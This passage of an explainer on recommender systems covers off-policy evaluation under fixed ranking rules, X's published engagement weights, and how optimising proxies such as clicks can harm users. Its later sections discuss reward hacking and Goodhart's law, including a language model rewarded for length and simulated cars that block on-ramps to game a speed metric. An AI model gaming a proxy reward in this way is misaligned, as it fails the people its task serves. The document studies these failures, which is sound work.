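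The gain over BM25 also looks smaller when compared with a better rule. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested BM25 with RM3, which adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. It scored 0.303 on the same news collection, compared with 0.284 for the best BM25-trained network, although it was tuned using human judgements that the network didn't have. Of the 109 papers they reviewed that used this collection, a third had a baseline below 0.258, the median score in the 2004 competition that introduced the test. The BM25 baseline used by Dehghani and colleagues, at 0.250, is also below that median.

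### Learning from clicks on a fixed list

Once the rule is live and the service collects clicks, the rule becomes the logging policy. A fixed rule gives one list in each context a propensity of 1 and all other lists a propensity of 0, so IPS estimates their value as zero.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* illustrates this with three items, here called A, B and C. The rule always shows them in the order A, B, C, while the new policy varies the order:

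| List, top to bottom | Rule | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100% | 10% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 30% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 30% |
| B, C, A | 0% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 0% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 20% |

Every row in the log has the list A, B, C and an importance weight of 0.1/1 = 0.1. The estimate for the new policy is therefore a tenth of the rule's result, no matter how users responded.

The study's remedy uses the randomness in people's clicks. Its click-based estimator weights each item by how much more often users would click it under the new policy:

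V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a [p(a|x_i, π) / p(a|x_i, π₀)] · C_i(a) · R_i(a)

Here p(a|x, π) is the probability that a user in context x clicks item a when π makes the list. C is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise, and R is what followed the click, such as a purchase or minutes of viewing. The click probabilities below come from the study, and the minutes are invented:

| Item | Clicks under the rule | Clicks under the new policy | Weight | Minutes watched after a click |
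|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 55% | 0.6875 | 2 |
| B | 50% | 39% | 0.78 | 3 |
| C | 20% | 48% | 2.4 | 5 |

The rule yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.1 minutes per request, and the new policy would yield 4.67. IPS on whole lists estimates 0.41 for the new policy, and weighting each position separately gives 1.49. Relying on either estimate would mean rejecting the better policy. The click-based estimate is 0.6875 × 1.6 + 0.78 × 1.5 + 2.4 × 1.0 = 4.67, which is correct.

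If the click probabilities are known, the estimator is unbiased under two conditions. First, any item that users might click under the new policy must have some chance of a click under the old one. Second, the average reward after a click, R, must depend only on the user and the item, not on the rest of the list. An item's expected contribution is then p(a|x, π₀) · R · p(a|x, π)/p(a|x, π₀), and the old click probability cancels as the propensity does in IPS.

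An item that the rule never displays gets no clicks, so the method can evaluate a new order for the items on the screen but not an item from outside the list. In most of the study's simulations, the lists had six places and the catalogue had six items, so users could see every item. A test built on KuaiRec had ten items for six places. With fixed old and new policies, its estimates were noticeably biased, though they had less error than those from the older methods.

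In practice, engineers also have to predict the click probabilities. If C has always been last, they can't tell from the log how many people would click it in first place. Two-tower models have the same problem with position. Suppose the engineers predict that C would get clicks 24% of the time under the new policy, instead of 48%. The estimate falls to 3.47 minutes, and the better policy again looks worse than the rule. The method depends most on these predictions when the reward is the click itself. R is then always 1, so if the predictions for the old policy are right, the estimate is on average the sum of the predicted click probabilities for the new policy.

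Training is difficult for the same reason as evaluation. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017), a study of machine translation, describes sampling bias as unavoidable with deterministic logging, because importance weights cannot correct for which outputs the old system produced.

### Finding accidental experiments

Changes to the rules over time can supply the missing variation. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) points out that showing ad A on Monday and ad B on Tuesday is equivalent to choosing between them by coin toss, provided that traffic is equal on the two days, the visitors are alike, and nobody changed the rule in response to the data under analysis. Each ad's propensity is then its share of impressions over the whole period.

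They tested the idea on a month of logs from an advertising company with 880,000 ads. They estimated propensities by counting how often each ad had appeared on each page, and capped the weights at 20. A policy trained this way had an estimated click rate of 1.32%, compared with 1.11% for a random choice among ads that had appeared on the page. An ordinary reward model, free to choose any ad, had an estimated click rate of zero, and a check showed that it had chosen implausible ads rather than good ones the old system had overlooked. Capping the weights biases estimates downwards, so the method can miss a good policy, but it is unlikely to greatly overrate a bad one if the propensities are accurate.

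Even a rule that never changes has borderline cases. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) uses these cases to evaluate other policies. Suppose a shop sends a coupon to every customer with a score above 0.70. Customers at 0.69 and 0.71 are almost the same, so comparing them is close to a random experiment. If customers just above the threshold spend €12 and those just below spend €10, the coupon adds €2. Lowering the threshold to include another 10% of customers would raise average spending by €0.20, before the cost of the coupons.

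To handle several actions and many customer features, the method replaces the propensity with the average probability of an action among nearby contexts. This average is 0 or 1 far from a boundary and about a half on it. The calculation assumes that nothing except the coupon makes spending jump at the threshold, and that the coupon has the same effect on everyone. The second assumption is unlikely to hold across all customers but is reasonable for small changes to the threshold. Narita and colleagues applied the method to the online marketplace Mercari and estimated that offering a coupon to more customers would bring in more revenue than it cost.

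### What a little randomness costs

A more dependable solution is to occasionally replace the rule's choice with a random one. Suppose a service with a million requests a day does this for 1% of them, choosing from 1,000 items. If users click the rule's choices 20% of the time and random ones 5% of the time, the overall click rate falls by 0.15 percentage points, a loss of 0.75% of clicks. The loss is small, but the data provide little information about a new policy that always disagrees with the rule. Such a policy matches only about ten random choices a day, each with a weight of 100,000. If users click its choices 10% of the time, a month of data contains about 30 useful clicks, and the estimated click rate has a relative standard error of about 18%.

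Choosing at random from the rule's top ten instead would yield about 3,000 useful clicks and a standard error of about 2%, provided the new policy also chooses from those ten. It would probably also reduce recommendation quality less, because those items should be nearly as good as the rule's first choice. But the log would still have no data on the other 990 items, including any good ones the rule ranks low.

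New items make this trade-off harder, because the old policy has never shown them. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) simulated a film service with 800 old films and 200 new ones. An existing method that encourages varied choices sometimes performed far worse than the policy it replaced. They then required a cautious estimate of the new policy's value, based on clipped IPS, to be at least 95% of the old policy's value. With this requirement, performance nearly always stayed above that level, but the system hardly ever showed a new film.

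The reason is that IPS assigns no value to a film with no history. If a policy copies the old one except for a share ε of new films, its estimated value is (1 − ε) times the old value, so ε can't exceed 5%, and the margin for uncertainty lowers the limit further. Kiyohara and colleagues therefore spread exploration over several releases. When one release performs better than the minimum, the next can use the surplus to try more new films. In their tests, this produced much more exploration without violating the safety requirement.

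### Rules that remove clicks

Rules can also clean the training data. People click by accident or out of passing curiosity, and a common way to find such clicks is to look for those the recommender predicts badly. In *RuleAgent* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a language model, GPT-4o mini, assigns each click a confidence score, writes rules for spotting bad clicks, retrains the recommender without those clicks, and revises the rules based on the results. One rule discards a click if its training loss is among the highest 5% three times. Another discards a click if its loss swings above 0.8 and below 0.06 four times.

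The system treats the discarded clicks as negatives in the BPR loss instead of retraining from scratch. This cut training time to about a quarter with almost the same accuracy. But if a discarded click was genuine, an item the user liked becomes a false negative.

The researchers first ran the agent on the 100 most active users of each dataset, because of the cost of the language model. They then applied the rules it had found to the full data. The table gives the share of held-out items that a standard model, LightGCN, placed in its top 20:

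| Dataset | No filter | Best earlier filter | RuleAgent's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty (shopping) | 12.98% | 13.35% | 13.36% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 5.84% | 5.91% | 6.01% |
| Gowalla (places visited) | 10.89% | 11.04% | 11.34% |

These gains of 3% to 4% over no filter are modest. The gain was 59% on the 100-user version of Yelp, so tests on a few very active users are a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

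The tests also don't establish that the discarded clicks were mistakes. A high loss means that the model gave the click a low probability, which also happens when someone who usually watches cooking videos discovers opera. And 5% of clicks lie above the 95th percentile however clean the data are. The agent's explanations are also unreliable. In one example, it halved its confidence in a single click because the model's overall performance had worsened, and suggested that the click might be malicious, though a click is one of thousands even in the small datasets. A filter like this could remove the evidence of unusual tastes that a recommender most needs to suggest less popular items.

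### Starting a new system from a rule

Imitating a rule helps most when real labels are scarce. When Dehghani and colleagues trained their network only on human judgements for about 200 queries, it scored 0.179. Training it on BM25's rankings first and then on those judgements raised the score to 0.291, slightly above the 0.284 it reached when trained on BM25's rankings alone. Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues tried similar initial training on a network that already had general language training, and had 59,000 real questions to train it on afterwards. The initial training made almost no difference: 78.1% of answers were in the top 20 with it and 78.3% without it.

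Adding the two models' scores gave a better result. On Natural Questions, the BM25 copy and the network trained on real answers together reached 83.0%, above either alone. On SQuAD, another set of questions, adding the copy raised the score of the network trained on real answers from 52.0% to 73.0%. The rule was worth keeping as one part of the system because it made up for the other model's weaknesses.

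Real labels can correct a rule's errors only if they cover the cases the rule gets wrong. Suppose a podcast app ranks shows by number of subscribers and trains its first model to copy that order. New shows stay at the bottom, where few listeners see them, so further training on clicks only makes the model better at ordering shows that were already popular. To correct this, the app has to show listeners some new shows anyway and judge the model by their responses, because any test of agreement with the rule would penalize the model for ranking a good new show above a popular one.

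## What stands in for user satisfaction in a working recommender?

A service that judges its model by people's responses has to decide which responses count and how much. Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes Facebook's goal as showing people posts they "find valuable". Logs don't show whether someone found a post valuable, so large platforms predict the actions they can record and add up the predictions.

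### One score from several predictions

For each candidate post, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The value formula turns these estimates into a ranking score:

score = Σ_k w_k · P(action k)

Here w_k is the weight the company has chosen for action k. (It is unrelated to the importance weights used to correct a log.) Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top of the feed.

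Suppose a like has a weight of 0.5 and a repost a weight of 1, and the feed has room for one of two posts:

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(repost) | Score if a reply weighs 13.5 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political taunt | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.425 | 0.170 |
| Landscape photo | 30% | 1% | 3% | 0.315 | 0.230 |

Lowering the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 moves the photo above the taunt, although the user and the predictions stay the same. The order flips at a weight of 8. The probabilities are invented, but X, formerly Twitter, disclosed the weight of 13.5 in 2023 and the weight of 5 in 2026.

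Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish between estimating the formula's probabilities and setting its weights. The probabilities are forecasts that engineers can check against what users did, while the weights are judgements about what each reaction is worth. Reweighting a log or choosing better negatives can improve the forecasts, but it doesn't help engineers set the weights.

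Adding the terms is also a choice, and it lets one action make up for another at a fixed rate. With a weight of 5 on replies and 0.5 on likes, ten extra percentage points of like probability cancel out one missing point of reply probability. Li and Gao simulated an alternative using a rebuilt version of X's 2023 ranker and posts about the 2024 US election. They multiplied the sum by a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that drops when the predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. The gate moved exposure from low-credibility to high-credibility sources. None of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried achieved 80% of that shift, and counting only replies and quotes achieved 7%.

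In the same simulation, X's 2026 weights produced almost the same order of posts as the 2023 weights, with a rank correlation of 0.995, which is a useful check on the two-post example. The order probably changed little because the simulated ranker predicted so many replies that they still supplied about half of the average score at a weight of 5.

### What X has published

Twitter released much of its ranking code in March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls this the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter adjusted the formula's weights too often to keep them in the code, so it stored and published them separately. It soon replaced the first published set, which, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm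 Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, it described as left over from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive.

X published the code of a new system on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's Algorithm Source Code Drops*, 2026), and updated it in May. X (2026) says in its description of the May code that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The 2023 ranker used several thousand features of the user, author and post. The new one, a Transformer adapted from the language model Grok-1, works from the user's history of likes, replies and other actions.

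X's algorithm still uses a weighted sum of predicted actions. The May description lists fifteen of them, from liking a post to reporting its author's content. Welcome actions have positive weights and unwelcome ones negative weights, but the description doesn't give the values. A larger release in August included the parameters for weighting different signals, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

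The table combines the 2023 list with August values from Social Media Today and JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code. A dash means these sources give no separate weight.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | 75 | – |
| Copy the post's link | – | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 | – |
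| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 | – |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | – |
| Quote, or send in a private message | – | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 | – |
| Each second spent on the post | – | 0.004 |
| Tap "not interested" | −74, with mute and block | −43 |
| Mute the author | −74, as above | −59 |
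| Block the author | −74, as above | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The formula multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action by that action's weight, which is 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. A 4% chance of a like adds 0.02 to the score, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a report subtracts 0.023. A claim spread online that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), but it wrongly applies the weights to counts of past actions.

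JOPR reports that, according to the code, rare actions need larger weights for their small probabilities to affect the ranking at all. Some of the weight of 20 on copied links could therefore reflect how rarely people copy them, though X may also want people to share posts elsewhere, as Social Media Today infers.

X also adjusts the summed score with several hand-set rules. An author's second post in the ranking keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones at least 25%. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. The company therefore uses a learned model to make predictions from users' histories, but still decides by hand how much those predictions count.

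Users' data remains private, and the model packaged with the May release is a small version with two Transformer layers. Outsiders can read the August weights and run parts of the code, but they can't confirm that the live feed uses those weights.

### From clicks to watch time to "meaningful" interactions

Companies have usually changed their proxies to fix a fault in the previous one. YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, since a click counted in full even if the viewer left after ten seconds. In 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time instead.

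Suppose 10% of people click a video with a misleading thumbnail and watch for 20 seconds, while 4% click one with an honest thumbnail and watch for five minutes. The first video gets more clicks, but the second averages 12 seconds of viewing per recommendation, compared with 2 for the first. Measuring watch time instead of clicks dealt with this kind of clickbait, but it was flawed too, because people also keep watching out of inertia. YouTube later acknowledged that not all watch time is equal and added viewers' survey answers to its signals.

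In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would aim for "meaningful social interactions". The company argued that talking with friends and family was good for people, while passively reading articles and watching videos might not be. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The new scoring gave comments and reshares much more weight than likes.

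In internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises a follow-up by the Washington Post, which traced how the company had changed the weights on emoji and other factors over the years. An angry-face reaction once counted as much as five likes, but Facebook cut its weight to zero in 2020.

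Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, noticed that replies were the most important signal in the formula Twitter published in 2023, and he called the formula "very similar" to Facebook's (quoted in Messing, 2023, *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*).

### What an action reveals

*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) uses the term *value-faithfulness* for how much more likely people are to take an action on an item they value than on one they don't. A like is more faithful than a click, because people click on items whether or not they value them.

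A like can be much stronger evidence than a click that a user was glad to see a post. Suppose a user is glad to have seen half of the posts in a feed. The user likes 10% of those posts and 2% of the rest, and clicks on 30% of those posts and 25% of the rest. A liked post then has an 83% chance of being one the user was glad to see (10 out of 12), while a clicked post has a 55% chance (30 out of 55). But the user likes only 6% of all posts. For the other 94%, the chance is 48%, close to the 50% for the whole feed.

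| Signal | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The title or thumbnail appealed | The user had not yet seen the content |
| Time spent | The content held the user's attention | People also stare at things they dislike |
| Like | The user approved | Most satisfied users don't press the button, and some press it to be polite |
| Reply | The user cared enough to write | Thanks and insults count the same |
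| Repost or copied link | The user wanted others to see it | The purpose may be to mock it |
| Follow | The user wants more from this author | It is a verdict on the author more than on the post |
| "Not interested", mute or report | The user wants less of this | These are rare, and some people report opponents out of spite |
| Coming back next week | The service was worth another visit | Habit has the same effect, and no single post gets the credit |

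Narayanan was glad that the 2023 formula included no prediction of whether a user would pause on a post while scrolling. He argues that ranking by such involuntary responses amplifies trashy content that people can't help looking at but would never choose to share. But the August 2026 weights include time spent on the post. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04 to the score, as much as an 8% chance of a like.

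Replies are the most disputed signal. Li and Gao treat them as a sign of thought, because replying means reading a post and composing an answer, whereas a like or repost takes one click. Their data give this some support. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 46% of all replies, reposts and quotes when the post linked to a high-credibility source, and 33% when it linked to a low-credibility one.

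Yet people also put effort into replies when they are angry. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users in which replying was the action that most clearly went against people's stated values, because they replied to posts they disagreed with. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. The two findings are compatible because effort is evidence that someone cared about a post, whether or not they were glad to see it.

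### How companies choose the weights

Value-faithfulness is one of three properties that *Choosing the Right Weights* recommends considering. The second is noise, meaning how much the model's predictions of an action would vary if engineers trained it on a different sample of data. Rare actions tend to be noisy because the model has few examples to learn from. The third is strategy-robustness, or how hard it is for creators to attract the action without improving their content. For example, ending every post with "Agree or disagree?" is an easy way to get replies. These properties can conflict, so an action that is strong evidence of value may still deserve a modest weight if the model predicts it badly.

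Companies can also test weights directly, with A/B tests that compare *retention*, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or longer. These tests avoid the need to interpret each action, but retention changes slowly and by small amounts. If 60% of users normally return, a company needs about 3.8 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points.

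JOPR counts about sixty predictions in X's August code. If each prediction's weight could take only two values, there would be about 10¹⁸ combinations, far too many to test. Someone has to guess which few changes are worth trying, and often has to judge them by quicker measures, such as time spent, instead of retention.

Somebody also has to decide which results matter. Messing writes that companies value engagement because engaging posts keep people logged in, so they see more advertisements and produce more data for ad targeting. He also found that Twitter's 2023 code sent its testing system separate statistics on Elon Musk's posts and on those of prominent Democrats and Republicans. If managers considered these figures when deciding whether to launch a change, the company was partly optimising for its owner's reach and the balance between parties.

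Some adjustments openly serve a business goal. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four. Narayanan warns that this does not necessarily mean two to four times the audience, because reach also depends on how users respond and how the system reacts to them. Only Twitter could have measured the effect, by running an A/B test.

X's response to the angry replies shows how judgement about value enters the formula. In July 2026, the company raised the reply weight for posts by friends instead of lowering it for everyone, on the assumption that replies between friends are more welcome than replies to strangers. Bier called this a "15x boost", but in the code that JOPR examined, X adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes it four times as large. The increase applies only to original posts, and only when the viewer and the author follow each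 other. If the landscape photo came from such a friend, its score would rise from 0.23 to 0.38. Bier said that the change had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, but did not explain how X decides which posts are ragebait.

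## Why can optimising a stand-in for satisfaction make users worse off?

A value formula is a guess about which actions go with satisfaction. Even a reasonable guess can do harm. In the earlier example, users click item A 10% of the time and item B 20% of the time. Suppose 90% of the people who click A are glad they did, but only 30% of those who click B are, perhaps because B has a misleading title. Showing A then produces a satisfied visit 9% of the time, and showing B produces one 6% of the time.

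| Policy | How often it shows B | Clicks | Satisfied visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0% | 10% | 9.0% |
| Logging policy | 20% | 12% | 8.4% |
| Target policy | 80% | 18% | 6.6% |
| Always B | 100% | 20% | 6.0% |

IPS correctly estimated that the target policy would get clicks 18% of the time, and an A/B test that counted clicks would confirm this. The mistake is using clicks as the reward, which better estimation can't fix. A log a hundred times as long would cut the estimate's standard deviation from 2.5 percentage points to 0.25, and the company would launch the worse policy with more confidence. If the log recorded satisfaction, the same method would show that the target policy is worse. The 72 satisfied visits from A would count a quarter each and the 12 from B four times each, for an estimated satisfaction rate of 66 in 1,000, or 6.6%.

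Someone checking the log would probably not notice the problem. Clicks and satisfaction, each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, have a correlation of 0.82 across the 1,000 impressions, where 1 is a perfect match. Of the 120 people who clicked, 84 were satisfied, and nobody was satisfied in the 880 impressions without a click. But the service can only choose which item to show, not who clicks, and the two measures lead to opposite choices of item.

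### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people try to use them for control. A later wording of *Goodhart's law* is better known and says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

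*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy imperfectly tracks the goal, because the highest scores are partly due to luck. If satisfaction and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a video four points above average on the proxy is on average two points above average in satisfaction. Choosing it still helps, but less than one would expect from its score. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Among people who watch for five to thirty minutes an evening, more minutes may well mean a better evening, but that is weak evidence about someone who watches for four hours.

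In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model whose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are long. Training the model to write at length makes its answers longer but no better. The two-item example is closest to this mechanism, because people have to click before they can be satisfied, yet the clicks added by showing B seldom lead to satisfaction. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone who manipulates the proxy, such as a creator who posts just to get replies.

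How much harm a proxy's error does depends on how extreme the error can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a bell curve, the problem is very mild. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest proxy scores come mostly from huge errors, and among those scores the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes between a benign case, where more optimisation keeps helping, a weak case, where it becomes useless, and a strong case, where it does damage.

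The harm also depends on where the proxy's errors occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case where large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, so maximising the proxy minimises the goal. Clickbait is similar because the items whose clicks most overstate their value are often worth very little to users.

### Almost every proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy at all. They call two rewards *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

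J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the average totals of the two rewards that a policy earns. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a change that raises one can never lower the other. This is the case when both rewards rank all the policies in the same order, or when one of them gives every policy the same score. The main theorem is that these are the only unhackable pairs of rewards if the set of policies contains an *open set*, which roughly means that it contains some policy and every slightly altered version of it.

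Three new items show why the condition is so demanding:

| Item | Clicks | Satisfied visits |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 5% |
| D | 20% | 6% |
| E | 30% | 15% |

Clicks and satisfaction rank these items in the same order, but they can rank policies differently. A policy that always shows D gets more clicks than one that shows C 55% of the time and E 45% of the time (20% versus 19%), but fewer satisfied visits (6% versus 9.5%). To prevent every such reversal, the gaps between items must be in the same proportion on both measures, which is almost as strict as requiring the proxy to be the goal.

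The theorem applies to the set of all randomised policies. It also applies to smaller sets that seem safer, such as policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, or policies that nearly always make the same choice in a given situation. It assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

But the theorem is about what could happen. A company that maximised clicks when choosing among C, D and E would end up always showing E, which is also the best item for its users. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable rewards need not lead to actual hacking, and concede that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition counts a policy with few clicks and very happy users as a problem, though a company that optimises clicks is unlikely to adopt such a policy.

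Optimising a proxy is also less risky when the choice is among a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though this leaves out the kitchen. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe, because the robot would then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms. In this example, omissions are harmless as long as everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the reward includes. A value formula that counts likes and replies but omits accuracy, sleep and mood seems unlikely to meet that condition.

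Skalse and colleagues stated that any finite list with at least two distinguishable policies allows a proxy that is safe without being equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by excluding lists in which all the policies lie on one line. Policies for A and B lie on one line because the share of B determines everything else. A proxy that distinguishes between these policies either ranks them exactly as satisfaction does or, like clicks, ranks them in the opposite order.

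### Limiting how far the policy moves

If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy "hackable" doesn't help engineers tell good proxies from bad ones. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that people choose proxies that track the goal in the behaviour they are used to. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is above zero, over the situations and actions that occur under a *base policy*. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

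One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. But cars trained to maximise average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

Clicks count as a correlated proxy for A and B if the description of the situation includes how the particular user would react, which the recommender can't observe. The correlation between clicks and satisfaction is then 0.82, as in the log, and the target policy is a case of reward hacking because satisfied visits fall from 8.4% to 6.6%. If the description gives only each item's average reward, the correlation is −1 and clicks don't qualify.

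Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. It uses the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared), a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one. For single recommendations, this is the average of (w − 1)² over the logging policy's choices, where w is the importance weight. In the example it is 0.8 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.2 × (4 − 1)² = 2.25. The limit is

ΔR / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ ΔP / σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

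where ΔR and ΔP are the changes in the true reward and the proxy, and σ_R and σ_P are their standard deviations under the base policy. The first term in the brackets is the improvement in the proxy. The second is the part of it that could be illusory, which grows as the policy moves further and as the correlation weakens.

For the target policy, the six-point gain in clicks is 0.18 standard deviations, and the possible illusion is 0.86. The formula therefore allows satisfied visits to fall by as much as 23 percentage points, although they can fall by only 8.4. This limit is useless as a forecast, but it is correct as a warning that satisfied visits could fall. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter limit by finding the true reward that would be worst for the new policy, given the correlation. That limit allows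 a fall of 19 points.

To use the limit in training, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the proxy minus a penalty of λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1 − r²). In the example, each percentage point of probability moved from A to B adds 0.1 points of clicks but 0.46 points of penalty, so the policy doesn't change. The correlation would have to be above 0.99 for the clicks gained by moving to B to exceed the penalty. It has to be so high because most of the variation in clicks comes from differences between users that the choice of item doesn't affect. The penalty also blocks a move towards A, which would make users happier, though a log of clicks gives no reason to try it.

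Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in several simulations, none of them a recommender. The table shows the true reward, for which higher is better, and uses the best of their χ² penalties:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
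| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty produced a worse policy than the base policy in every task. Adding the penalty made the proxy useful, although most of the possible improvement in the pandemic task was still not achieved. These figures are favourable because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty. A service that could measure satisfaction well enough to do the same would have less need of a proxy.

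### One number for noise and for drift

The χ² divergence is closely related to the variance of IPS. Importance weights average exactly 1, so expanding the square gives

E[(w − 1)²] = E[w²] − 2 + 1, and therefore E[w²] = 1 + χ²

CASP limits variance using the mean squared weight, or "support burden", which is 3.25 in the example. According to *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026), the use of χ² to describe the variance of importance weights dates back to work published in 2010.

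A limit on drift should therefore both keep estimates of clicks steady and limit the damage if clicks are the wrong goal. This is an inference from combining the two results. Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance between their problem and learning from logs superficial, because their problem comes from a wrong reward and the other from missing data. They leave open whether methods for logs would prevent reward hacking. The nearest result is in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same 1 + χ² to measure how well the accuracy of a learned reward carries over to a new policy. But the errors it studies come from too little data, and more data would fix them. In the two-item example, users have seen both items hundreds of times and the proxy is still wrong.

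Both kinds of protection also fail to cover actions the old policy never took. Liu and colleagues point out that a correlation measured under that policy does not constrain the true reward of such actions. This is the support condition again, since a correlated proxy does not guarantee that people would be glad to have clicked an item nobody has seen.

Repeated retraining can gradually remove the protection. Suppose a service raises the share of B from 20% to 80% in six releases of ten points each, and each release becomes the base policy for the next. Each step has a χ² divergence of at most 0.07, compared with 2.25 for the whole move. Satisfied visits fall by only 0.3 points per step, which is easy to miss, but the service still ends up with the same bad policy. To prevent this, engineers would have to measure drift from a fixed policy that they had independent reason to trust.

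### When people watch more than they want to

So far the example has assumed that B's clicks are disappointing. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a reason why what users do might differ from what benefits them. A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may want the host to refill it or to take it away. If the bowl held salad, the host should probably refill it. A host who looks only at how much the guest eats can't tell these cases apart.

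In their model, a user watches one item after another. Each item is worth v on average while the user is interested, and takes time that would be worth W to the user elsewhere. After each item, the user remains interested with probability q. With probability p, an item also triggers the user's impulsive side, which goes straight on to the next item without making a decision. The reflective side can stop only when the impulsive side isn't triggered. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing about the impulsive side.

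A session therefore has a phase in which the user gets something out of each item, followed by one in which the user has had enough but keeps going. The expected number of items and the expected net benefit are

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p · W/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1:

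| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
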